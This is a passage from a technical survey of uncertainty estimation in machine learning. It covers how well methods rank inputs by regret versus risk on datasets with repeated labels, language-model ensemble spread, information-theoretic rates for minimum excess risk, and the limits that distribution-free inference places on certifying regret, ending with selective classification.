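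On Treeversity#6, one of two sets of labels for the same photographs of trees, regret made up only 23% of the risk. The ranking of methods by risk correlated at 0.25 with the ranking by regret, although the regret rankings from different seeds still agreed at 0.82. PostNet, a network that estimates how much training evidence supports each prediction, was best at ordering the images by risk but eleventh at ordering them by regret. BatchEnsemble, a low-compute ensemble whose members share most of their weights, was best for regret and seventh for risk. This is the clearest real example of the difference between Chow's rule and the regret rule, but it comes from a single dataset.

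### The epistemic estimate often orders regret worse than the total

With the estimates that current methods produce, sorting inputs by total uncertainty usually identifies high-regret inputs better than sorting by expected regret, which the regret rule prescribes. The table gives normalised regret areas on CIFAR-10H (lower is better). SWAG draws ensemble members from a Gaussian fitted to the weights that a network passes through late in training. An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass.

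| Method | Epistemic, 0/1 loss | Aleatoric, 0/1 loss | Total, 0/1 loss | Epistemic, log loss | Total, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.347 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.969 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.476 | 0.466 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% | 0.868 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.501 |
| SWAG | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.246 | 0.216 |
| Evidential network | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

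The total estimate was at least as good as the epistemic one for all fourteen methods under both losses, except for one method under the Brier loss, where it was slightly worse. Even the aleatoric estimate, which is supposed to measure noise, detected 0/1 regret far better than the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate.

Much of the gap under 0/1 loss comes from ties, because the epistemic estimate is zero whenever all members choose the same class. The benchmark accepts tied images in random order, so a method whose estimates are nearly all tied, such as the Laplace approximation, scores close to 1. The total estimate is one minus the highest average probability, which differs from image to image. It also helps predict regret, because these networks tend to choose the wrong class when no class has a high probability.

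The theorem behind the regret rule still holds because it applies to the exact posterior, which these methods only approximate. Nearly every image is tied under the Laplace approximation, so breaking ties with the total estimate should bring the area close to 0.103.

Under log loss there are few exact ties, and the differences are smaller. Total uncertainty probably does best there because it also reflects errors that the members share. If a network is unsure of an image that annotators find easy, all its dropout samples may give similarly flat probabilities. Their disagreement is then low, but total uncertainty is high because the probabilities are flat. This advantage should shrink on more ambiguous data, where flat probabilities would more often be correct.

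### The best ordering with the largest regret

Evidential networks had the lowest normalised regret area on CIFAR-10H under log loss, 0.153, but the largest raw area of all.

| Method | Normalised area | Raw area, in nats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.814 | 90.3% |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.112 | 90.0% |
| SNGP | 0.370 | 0.122 | 94.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.136 | 95.9% |

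Averaged over all coverages, the images that the evidential network accepted had about seven times as much regret as those that SWAG accepted. The two methods chose the correct class almost equally often, so the evidential network's probabilities must have been much further from the annotators' than SWAG's were.

The two areas can rank methods differently because the normalised one compares each method with the ideal order for its own predictor. Suppose the mail filter's score swaps the kinds of message with regrets of 0.02 and 0.10, as in the table at the start of this section. If the filter's regret on the last kind then rises from 0.30 to 0.80, the raw area rises from 0.046 to 0.066. The normalised area falls from 0.22 to 0.10, because the same swap is now small compared with the damage a random order would do.

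The raw area is therefore a better basis for choosing a method to deploy, and the average regret at the required coverage is better still. The normalised area shows whether an uncertainty estimate contains information about its own predictor's regret. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of methods by the two areas had a correlation of only 0.54 under log loss.

### Why regret is a poor guide to labelling

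Active learning looks like a natural use for a regret estimate, since regret is the avoidable part of the loss. An active learner scores a pool of unlabelled inputs, buys labels for those with the highest scores, retrains and repeats. The best single input to label, however, is the one whose label lowers the loss of the retrained model most over all future inputs. Write g(x′, D) for the realised regret at x′ of a model trained on D. The ideal score for an input x is then

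s(x) = E[g(x′, D) − g(x′, D ∪ {(x, y)})],

where y is the label that x might receive and x′ is a random future input. The Bayes risk does not appear because retraining leaves it unchanged.

This score depends on regret across all inputs, not only at x. Suppose the filter's regret is 0.30 on a kind of message that makes up one in 10,000. A label that eliminated the regret on that kind, and changed nothing for other kinds, would lower the average regret by 0.00003. For a kind that makes up a fifth of the mail and has a regret of 0.02, a label that halved the regret would lower the average by 0.002, nearly 70 times as much.

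Under log loss, the expected regret is mutual information, so the input with the highest score is the one whose label is most informative about θ for a Bayesian learner. This no longer works when choosing a batch, because the highest-scoring inputs may all give the same information about θ. The benchmark used batches of 100 to 1,000 labels per round.

DCIC and APPA-REAL have repeated labels for the images in the pool as well, so Paplhám and colleagues could choose which images to label by their realised regret, the score that a perfect estimate would give. The table compares this method with random choice on the seven DCIC datasets that were large enough. The networks were trained on one label per image, and the results are averaged over eight rounds of labelling.

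| Dataset | Average accuracy, random | Average accuracy, true regret | Final accuracy, random | Final accuracy, true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 0.653 | 0.605 | 0.672 | 0.684 |
| MiceBone | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| Pig | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| Plankton | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.875 | 0.899 |
| Treeversity#1 | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.789 | 0.785 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.762 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
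| Turkey | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.829 | 0.855 |

True regret had a lower average accuracy than random choice on six of the seven datasets, but by the last round it was ahead on five of them. It therefore did worse mostly in the early rounds, perhaps because a network with few examples learns little from the images it gets most wrong. With annotators' distributions as training labels, true regret stayed within 3% of random choice throughout. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, had a higher average accuracy than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons across both kinds of labels.

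The results on APPA-REAL were more favourable to true regret. With the annotators' distributions, choosing by true regret gave lower test error than random choice for all fourteen methods, although ten of them did even better with one of their own estimates. With one label per image, true regret beat the method's own epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen. So true regret can help in choosing what to label, but it is not reliably better than alternatives that are easier to obtain, and it can do worse than random choice.

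In the CIFAR-10 runs, Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing which images to label for the same kind of network. Under log loss, higher accuracy went with lower average regret (correlation 0.76), but was only weakly related to how well the epistemic estimate ranked inputs by regret (0.17). An estimate can therefore do well on an active-learning benchmark by improving the network, even if it is a poor guide to when the network should abstain.

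### Distance from the best trade-off between risk and regret

By the joint theorem, a user who has to limit both risk and regret needs a weighted sum of the Bayes risk and the regret. A method that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately could in principle serve every such user, with the weights adjusted for each. To measure how close methods come to the optimum, Paplhám and colleagues computed the coverage, risk and regret of the optimal rules for 51 values of λ. For each optimal point, they found the nearest point that a weighted sum of the method's two estimates could reach, where the distance counts only the quantities on which the method was worse. They call the average distance the Pareto gap and scale it so that 0 is optimal and 1 corresponds to a random order.

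| Dataset | Median gap, best weighted sum | Reduction from the best single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.27 | 6% |
| Pig | 0.40 | 4% |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.28 | 9% |
| APPA-REAL | 0.27 | 3% |

Combining the estimates helped little, even though the weights were chosen on the test images, which biases the results in the combination's favor. BatchEnsemble had the largest reduction on Treeversity#6, at 22%.

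On most datasets, a small gain was all that anyone could expect. Since the Bayes risk is the risk minus the regret, we can rewrite the optimal score as

(1 − λ) r(x) + (2λ − 1) g(x),

and for λ between 1/2 and 1 neither weight is negative. If risk and regret put the images in the same order, every such sum does so too, and a single score is optimal for everyone. Only Pig and Treeversity#6 give a fair chance to see a benefit, because risk and regret clearly differ there and the regret ranking is reproducible. The small gains on those two are weak but genuine evidence that current methods do not separate noise from ignorance in a usable way.

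A strong correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates is less informative, though people sometimes take it as a sign of failure. On CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble's two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the true Bayes risk and regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, because the networks make most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous images.

### What the benchmark's regret contains

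The annotators' labels stand in for the truth, so the benchmark measures regret against people's opinions, including any mistakes they share. A limited number of labels also distorts the measurement. With k labels for an image and a true probability π, the squared gap between a prediction f and the annotators' average is, on average,

(f − π)² + π(1 − π)/k.

The extra term is noise that is included in the benchmark's regret estimate. At π = 0.5, it is 0.005 with fifty labels and 0.025 with ten. A perfect model would therefore appear to have some regret on ambiguous images and none on clear ones, which makes the regret task look more like selective prediction than it is. Multiplying the errors against two different labels, as in the previous section, would avoid this bias under squared and Brier loss.

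The measured regret also has several causes that the benchmark can't separate. It includes error from limited data, from a network that cannot represent the annotators' distribution, and from training that stops short of the best weights. In the active-learning runs that chose images at random, mean log-loss regret on CIFAR-10H fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different training recipe still had a regret of 0.34 nats. Some of this may come from the labels, because CIFAR-10's original labels and CIFAR-10H's votes came from different people. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to include all of these errors.

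Paplhám and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, with three random seeds on CIFAR-10H and DCIC and five on APPA-REAL. The ranking of individual methods could change with a larger network or different settings. The weak agreement between tasks is probably more robust, because it appeared on several kinds of images. Paplhám and colleagues call for new datasets with repeated labels on which risk and regret differ. These would need many images that people find ambiguous but networks predict well.

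### Language models with a stronger model as reference

In text, by contrast, much of a language model's loss is unavoidable because a sentence can usually continue in many ways. But repeated labels are rare, because most long passages occur only once. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) therefore used a larger model's prediction in place of the true distribution. It estimates a smaller model's regret on a passage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the larger model's distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) to the smaller model's. For example, Qwen2.5-72B served as the reference for smaller Qwen models.

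They compared this regret with the entropy of a single model's prediction, which is its total uncertainty under log loss, and with the spread of a small ensemble, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. At larger model sizes, spread ranked passages by regret better than entropy did. This reverses the result on CIFAR-10H, probably because high entropy in text often means only that many continuations are acceptable.

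The spread still misses whatever the members have in common. By definition,

average regret of the members = spread + regret of the combined prediction,

and only the spread is visible from the members' disagreement. In one family of models, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. The visible share of regret therefore grows with size, although both parts shrink. Its exact level depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

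Ensembles that take less compute to train show less of the regret. When members shared the first half of their training, their spread fell by about 63%, according to the fitted trend. Adding small trainable adapters to one late checkpoint, a common way to build an ensemble of large models, reduced the spread two to four times further than continuing to train all the weights.

The reference is the weak point of these tests. If the larger model learned from similar text, it may have the same gaps as the smaller ones, and the estimated regret will omit them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the size of the visible share depended on the reference. Their ranking results are therefore evidence that disagreement between models predicts where a stronger model would do better, which is enough for deciding when to pass a question to that model. The results are weaker evidence about regret against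 the true distribution.

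## What finite samples can and cannot establish about regret

Most datasets have one label per input and no stronger model as a reference. How much they reveal about regret depends on what the learner may assume. If its model class and prior are correct, its average regret falls at a known rate as examples accumulate. Without any assumptions, the learner cannot use single labels to distinguish a perfect predictor from a poor one.

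### The minimum excess risk

In *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Xu and Raginsky (2020) averaged expected regret over inputs and training sets and called the result the minimum excess risk. No learner with the same data can have a lower average regret under the same prior. More data never raise this minimum, because a learner can always ignore the extra examples.

Under log loss, the minimum excess risk is the average mutual information between a new label and the parameters θ. Xu and Raginsky bound it from above using the amount of information the training labels provide about θ.

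1. The total information in n labels is a sum: what the first label adds, what the second adds to that, and so on.
2. On average, each label adds no more than the one before it, because the learner has less left to find out.
3. The label of a new input comes after all n, so it adds at most the total divided by n.
4. For a smooth model with d parameters, the total grows like (d/2) ln n. One more example then adds only about d/(2n), which is the rate at which expected regret falls.

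Group B of the two-group example has one unknown probability, and the first label provides 0.193 nats of information about it. The first thousand labels together provide about 3.0 nats, an average of 0.003 each, and the next label adds only 0.0005.

The limits for the other losses follow from those for log loss. For a label coded 0 or 1, expected regret is at most half the mutual information under squared loss, and at most the square root of half the mutual information under 0/1 loss.

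| Loss | Rate | Approximate limit for d = 10, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | d/n | 0.0005 nats |
| Squared | d/n | 0.00025 |
| 0/1 | √(d/n) | 0.016 |

These limits can be close to the actual values. In group A, the mutual information is 0.0005 nats, which implies limits of 0.00025 under squared loss and 0.016 under 0/1 loss. The actual values are 0.00025 and 0.013. The rate under 0/1 loss is slow because of cases like this one, where two labels are almost equally likely. If the labels contain no noise, Xu and Raginsky recover the faster rate, with the VC dimension in place of the number of parameters.

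The theorem behind these rates requires that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that the model vary smoothly with them, and that different parameter values give different distributions. Neural networks violate the last condition, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

*Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues, 2021) proves a matching lower bound by treating learning as communication. The message is θ, the training set is the channel, the predictor is the receiver, and the predictor's average regret is the distortion. Rate-distortion theory gives the lowest distortion achievable with a given number of nats of information.

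The training set contains about (d/2) ln n nats of information about θ, or ½ ln n per parameter. Each nat about a parameter can reduce its error by a factor of e, so ½ ln n nats can reduce the error by a factor of √n and the squared error by a factor of n. Summing over d parameters gives a squared regret of order d/n. No summary of the same length would let the learner achieve a smaller order, even if someone who knew θ wrote it.

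The proof covers linear regression and some simple nonlinear models under squared loss. It does not carry over directly to networks with more parameters than examples, for which d/n would exceed 1. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that the constant in front of d/n can be very small when the data vary in only a few directions, so the parameter count alone can be misleading. They leave open the case of models without a fixed number of parameters.

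### One uncovered input

These rates are averages, and an average can be low even when regret on one input is high. Suppose one in 10,000 messages is of a rare kind, and the filter has a uniform prior over the probability that such a message is junk. About 90% of training sets of 1,000 messages contain none of these rare messages. When there are none, the filter's expected regret on such a message is 0.083 under squared loss, but this adds only 0.000008 to the average.

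A low average limits how many inputs can have high expected regret. If expected regret averages 0.00025, it can exceed 0.01 on at most 2.5% of inputs, since a larger share would push the average above 0.00025. The rate helps someone plan how much data to collect, but the learner still has to compute E(x, D) at each input to decide which ones to reject.

The rates also assume that some model in the class is true. A learner unsure which of several model families to use can put a prior on them. Xu and Raginsky show that the regret from picking the wrong one fades with more data if one of the families is right, and that otherwise part of the regret remains. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, found that when a learner fits a fixed family of distributions and acts as if the fit were true, its excess risk consists of an estimation error that vanishes with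 more data and a fixed approximation error, which expected regret does not include.

### Two worlds with the same data

We no longer assume that the model class is correct. We compare two worlds in which every input is new, as almost every photograph or patient record is.

- In the coin world, every label is a fresh flip of a fair coin.
- In the table world, each possible input has one fixed label, which a fair coin decided before anyone collected data.

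Suppose each label is either a new fair coin flip (the coin world) or read from a fixed table that was filled in by fair coin flips (the table world). If each input appears only once, every sequence of n labels has probability 1/2ⁿ in both worlds, so the data can't show which world produced them. A predictor that always gives 0.5 is optimal in the coin world but poor in the table world.

| Squared loss | Coin world | Table world |
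|---|---|---|
| True probability of label 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Bayes risk | 0.25 | 0 |
| Regret of predicting 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected loss of predicting 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We can estimate the expected loss in the last row from labelled data, but not how much of it is noise and how much is regret. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any estimate of regret computed from them does too. An estimate within 0.1 of the true regret would be at most 0.1 in the coin world and at least 0.15 in the table world. These ranges don't overlap, so in at least one of the worlds the estimate is off by more than 0.1 at least half the time, however large the dataset.

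A Bayesian learner must rely on its prior to decide whether to abstain. If it gives the table world a prior probability of w, the data never change that probability, so the expected regret of predicting 0.5 stays at 0.25w. With δ = 0.05, the learner answers every new input if w is at most 0.2 and abstains on every one otherwise.

The table world is extreme because the label of one input reveals nothing about any other. But a learner faces the same problem when the labels follow a rule too complex for it to discover. The labels then look like coin flips to the learner, even though a better predictor exists.

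### Confidence intervals that cannot shrink

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, used this kind of argument to prove a theorem about confidence intervals. Let π(x) be the true probability of label 1 at x. A distribution-free 90% interval contains π(x) for at least 90% of new inputs, on average over datasets, whatever the true distribution is. This requirement is weak because the interval may miss π(x) every time on some particular kind of input.

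Barber proves that if inputs never repeat, such an interval must also contain the label at least 90% of the time, because the data cannot rule out a table world, in which π(x) equals the label. Every label is 0 or 1, so an interval that contains the label must reach one end of the scale, which puts a lower bound on the expected width. The table gives this bound for 90% intervals when π(x) is the same for every input.

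| True probability | Lowest possible expected width |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |

The lower bound on interval width does not depend on the sample size n. Where π(x) is 0.5, a method can match the bound while ignoring the data, by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. Narrow intervals are possible when labels are nearly deterministic, because an interval around the usual label covers both the label and π(x). Barber also constructs a method whose width approaches the bound wherever a learner can estimate π(x) accurately, so no tighter general bound exists.

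The mean is even harder to estimate when numerical outcomes have no known upper limit. Suppose one case in a million has an outcome of 10 million. A dataset of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no such outcome, but the rare value adds 10 to the true mean. Since the rare value could be arbitrarily large, *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) concludes that any valid interval for the mean must have infinite expected width.

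### Counting repeats

Some inputs repeat, such as short search queries or forms with a few tick-boxes. Lee and Barber found that, for M equally common inputs and n examples, the narrowest possible interval has width of order M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), up to a constant ceiling. Intervals can therefore shrink only if n² is much larger than M.

The square appears because n examples form about n²/2 pairs, each with a 1/M chance of sharing an input, so a dataset contains about n²/(2M) repeated pairs. Each repeated pair allows the two-label estimate of regret described earlier, the product of the two prediction errors. Lee and Barber's estimator reduces to this product when an input occurs twice.

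For a perfect prediction of 0.5, one product has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average of K products has a standard error of 0.25/√K. Since regret is a squared distance, the uncertainty about the distance between prediction and π is roughly the square root of this standard error, so it shrinks like K^(−1/4), which gives the rate above. The table assumes a million possible inputs.

| Examples | Repeated pairs | Standard error of average regret | Its square root |
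|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | too few pairs | too few pairs |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0035 | 0.06 |

With 10,000 examples, at least 99% of the possible inputs never appear in the data. The inputs that appear more than once are a random sample of all inputs, so their average regret is evidence about the average regret on all inputs, but it does not show which inputs have high regret. Lee and Barber's interval therefore has the same half-width around every prediction, except where it is cut off at 0 or 1.

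Their lower bound uses a milder version of the table world, where each input's probability is 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. With a million inputs and 10,000 examples, the best test for telling this world from the coin world has a detection rate at most 0.2 above its false-alarm rate. Knowing how often each input appears does not help, because only the labels are uncertain.

The rate is encouraging, but with 100,000 examples from the million inputs, Lee and Barber's formula for a 90% interval still gives the whole range from 0 to 1, even around perfect predictions. They acknowledge that the constants may be far from the best possible and leave a practical version to later work.

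### What follows for certifying regret

Suppose we want an upper limit U(x) on the squared regret of each prediction f(x), and we want it to hold for at least 90% of new inputs under any distribution. If inputs never repeat, Barber's theorem implies that any such limit is nearly useless.

1. The regret at x is (f(x) − π(x))². If it is at most U(x), then π(x) lies within √U(x) of f(x), so the certificate provides a distribution-free interval for π(x).
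2. This interval must contain the label y for at least 90% of new inputs.
3. The label lies in the interval only if (f(x) − y)² is at most U(x).

The upper limit on regret, U(x), must therefore be at least as large as the observed loss on at least nine inputs in ten. In the coin world, the perfect prediction of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25, so U(x) can be below 0.25 on at most a tenth of inputs. A filter that answers only where U(x) ≤ 0.05 would reject nearly all inputs, as would a filter based on total loss. Without assumptions, the regret rule loses its intended advantage on noisy inputs.

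The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every distribution. The model's regret may still be low, and its own estimate may be right, although a good estimate and a bad one can look the same. Single labels can still support several weaker claims.

With 1,000 new labels, a user can estimate the average squared loss on accepted inputs to within about 0.04, with 95% confidence. Average regret is never larger than average loss, so showing that the loss is low also shows that the regret is low. This method works well for tasks like reading printed digits, where the labels contain little noise, but badly for credit scoring, where they contain more.

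Data with only one label per input can also show that regret is high, because a group's squared calibration error, as in Hoarau's test, is a lower bound on its average squared regret. Failing to find a large error does little to show that regret is low, because the groups with large errors may be ones nobody checked.

Samples can also be used to compare two models' regret, because the Bayes risk at an input is the same for every predictor. The difference between the models' average losses therefore equals the difference between their average regrets. If one filter has an average loss of 0.21 and another has 0.18 on the same mail, the second filter's average regret is 0.03 lower, even if nobody knows whether that regret is 0 or 0.18.

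### Assumptions that restore estimation

We can rule out the table world by assuming that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, so that nearby inputs act as approximate repeats. The usual form of this assumption, Lipschitz continuity, limits the change in π to a constant times the distance between inputs. We can also rule out the table world by assuming a model with d parameters. Barber lists the typical errors in estimating π under both assumptions, and from these we can work out how much data it takes to halve the error.

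| Assumption | Typical error in π | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model with d parameters | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |
| Lipschitz, one feature | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Lipschitz, ten features | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| Smoother function, ten features | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |

Relying on smoothness therefore takes few samples with one feature and very many with ten, unless the inputs lie close to a surface of lower dimension. The user also has to say in advance how smooth the function is, because an interval that is valid for rough functions cannot become much narrower at a given input when the true function is smooth. Barber notes that the results improve somewhat if the interval only has to cover the function's value at most inputs.

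A parametric class needs far less data, but if the true curve is not in the class, the approximation error described above remains.

Regret can be estimated without either assumption when inputs repeat, but someone has to collect the labels or reduce the inputs to a form that does repeat. For example, a filter could record only whether a message has few, several or many links. It would then have thousands of labels for each category and could estimate its regret precisely, but this would be regret relative to the best predictor that uses only those three categories.

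### Recent estimates of Bayes risk and excess risk

Average regret is average risk minus average Bayes risk, so an estimate of the Bayes risk would show how much of the average risk is regret. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) studies estimates based on soft labels, which are probabilities supplied for each input, or on the average of m ordinary labels for the same input. With 0/1 loss, the Bayes risk at an input is the probability of the less likely label. Estimating it as the share of whichever label appears less often in a small sample gives a value that is too low on average. When one label has a true probability of 0.5, the estimate is 0 with one label and averages 0.38 with ten. When the true probability is 0.95, ten labels give almost exactly the correct average, 0.05, because the less likely label is rarely in the majority.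 The paper proves that this bias shrinks faster as m grows when the two classes are well separated.

Soft labels carry a different risk. In one example from the same paper, poor soft labels put the estimated Bayes error above the test error of a Vision Transformer, a standard image classifier, so subtracting the estimate would have given that classifier a negative regret. A smaller overestimate would be harder to notice and would make a mediocre model look nearly optimal.

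*Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) limits a model's average squared regret on its own training inputs without repeated labels. Write wᵢ for the noise in label i and f* for the true mean. If the model has the lowest training error in its class and f* belongs to the class, then

average regret ≤ (2/n) Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)).

The right side of the inequality measures how much the model has fit the noise, and the method estimates it by resampling and refitting. The inequality holds because the model's training error cannot exceed that of f*. This step fails if f* is outside the class, so the method does not detect misspecification. The method also bounds only the average over the observed inputs, not the value at a new input.

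### Comparison with the best model in a class

Another option is to compare against the best model in a chosen class F instead of the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) bounds the error in estimating that best model's risk. One label per input is enough to compare the models in F. For abstention, such comparisons lead to a guarantee at each accepted input, which the average rates do not provide.

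In the simplest case, the labels are noiseless and the true classifier is in F. The learner keeps every classifier that agrees with all the training labels, answers where the kept classifiers all agree, and abstains elsewhere. The true classifier is among them, so the answers are always correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed this setting in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* and, according to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), found that no other rule that never errs can have higher coverage. Wherever two kept classifiers disagree, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

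Suppose the filter's class F consists of all rules of the form "junk if the message has at least t links". In the training sample, the wanted message with the most links has six, and the junk message with the fewest has nine. Every rule consistent with the sample gives the same label to any message with up to six links, and the same label to any with at least nine, so the filter abstains only at seven and eight. If F contained every possible assignment of labels to inputs, the filter would abstain on every input not in the sample.

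This rule makes the same decisions as the regret rule at its strictest setting, δ = 0, if the loss is 0/1 and the prior gives some weight to every classifier in F. Expected regret is then zero exactly where all consistent classifiers agree. A positive δ also accepts inputs on which a few unlikely classifiers disagree, but which inputs it accepts then depends on the prior.

When labels are noisy, usually no classifier agrees with all the data. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the approach to this case.

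1. Find the lowest training error of any classifier in F.
2. Keep every classifier whose training error is within some margin of it. The margin must be wide enough that the best classifier in F almost certainly stays.
3. Answer where all the remaining classifiers agree.

Every answer then matches that of the best classifier in F. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019) call this property pointwise-competitive in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*. Noise alone does not make the filter abstain. Once the data have eliminated every classifier that would deliver the shop's newsletter, the filter can mark it as junk even though four in ten recipients disagree.

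Elimination can take a lot of data. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of message and F contains all 1,024 ways of labelling them. With 1,000 examples, a simple margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.146 at 95% confidence. Changing the label of one kind raises the error by at most 0.1, so the filter abstains on everything, even if the labels contain no noise. With 100,000 examples the margin is 0.0146. The filter then answers on a kind that 60% of recipients call junk, where the wrong label adds 0.02 to the error, but still abstains on one that 55% call junk, where it adds 0.01. With sharper margins the filter abstains on fewer inputs, and Wiener and El-Yaniv prove that the share it abstains on shrinks towards zero under conditions on the class and the noise.

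The method also requires finding the classifier with the lowest training error, which can be hard to compute when labels are noisy. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* therefore uses an approximation in practice. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* gives an exact and efficient version for linear regression, which keeps each accepted prediction within a chosen distance of the best linear fit.

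A filter that matches the best classifier in F will still perform poorly if that classifier does. Suppose F contains only "always junk" and "always wanted", and 60% of the mail is junk. After enough examples only "always junk" remains, so the filter labels every message junk and never abstains. If recipients want every long reading list, the filter's true regret is 1 on each one, although its regret against the best classifier in F is zero. A richer class would reduce the true regret, but it would also contain more classifiers that disagree, so the filter would abstain more often.
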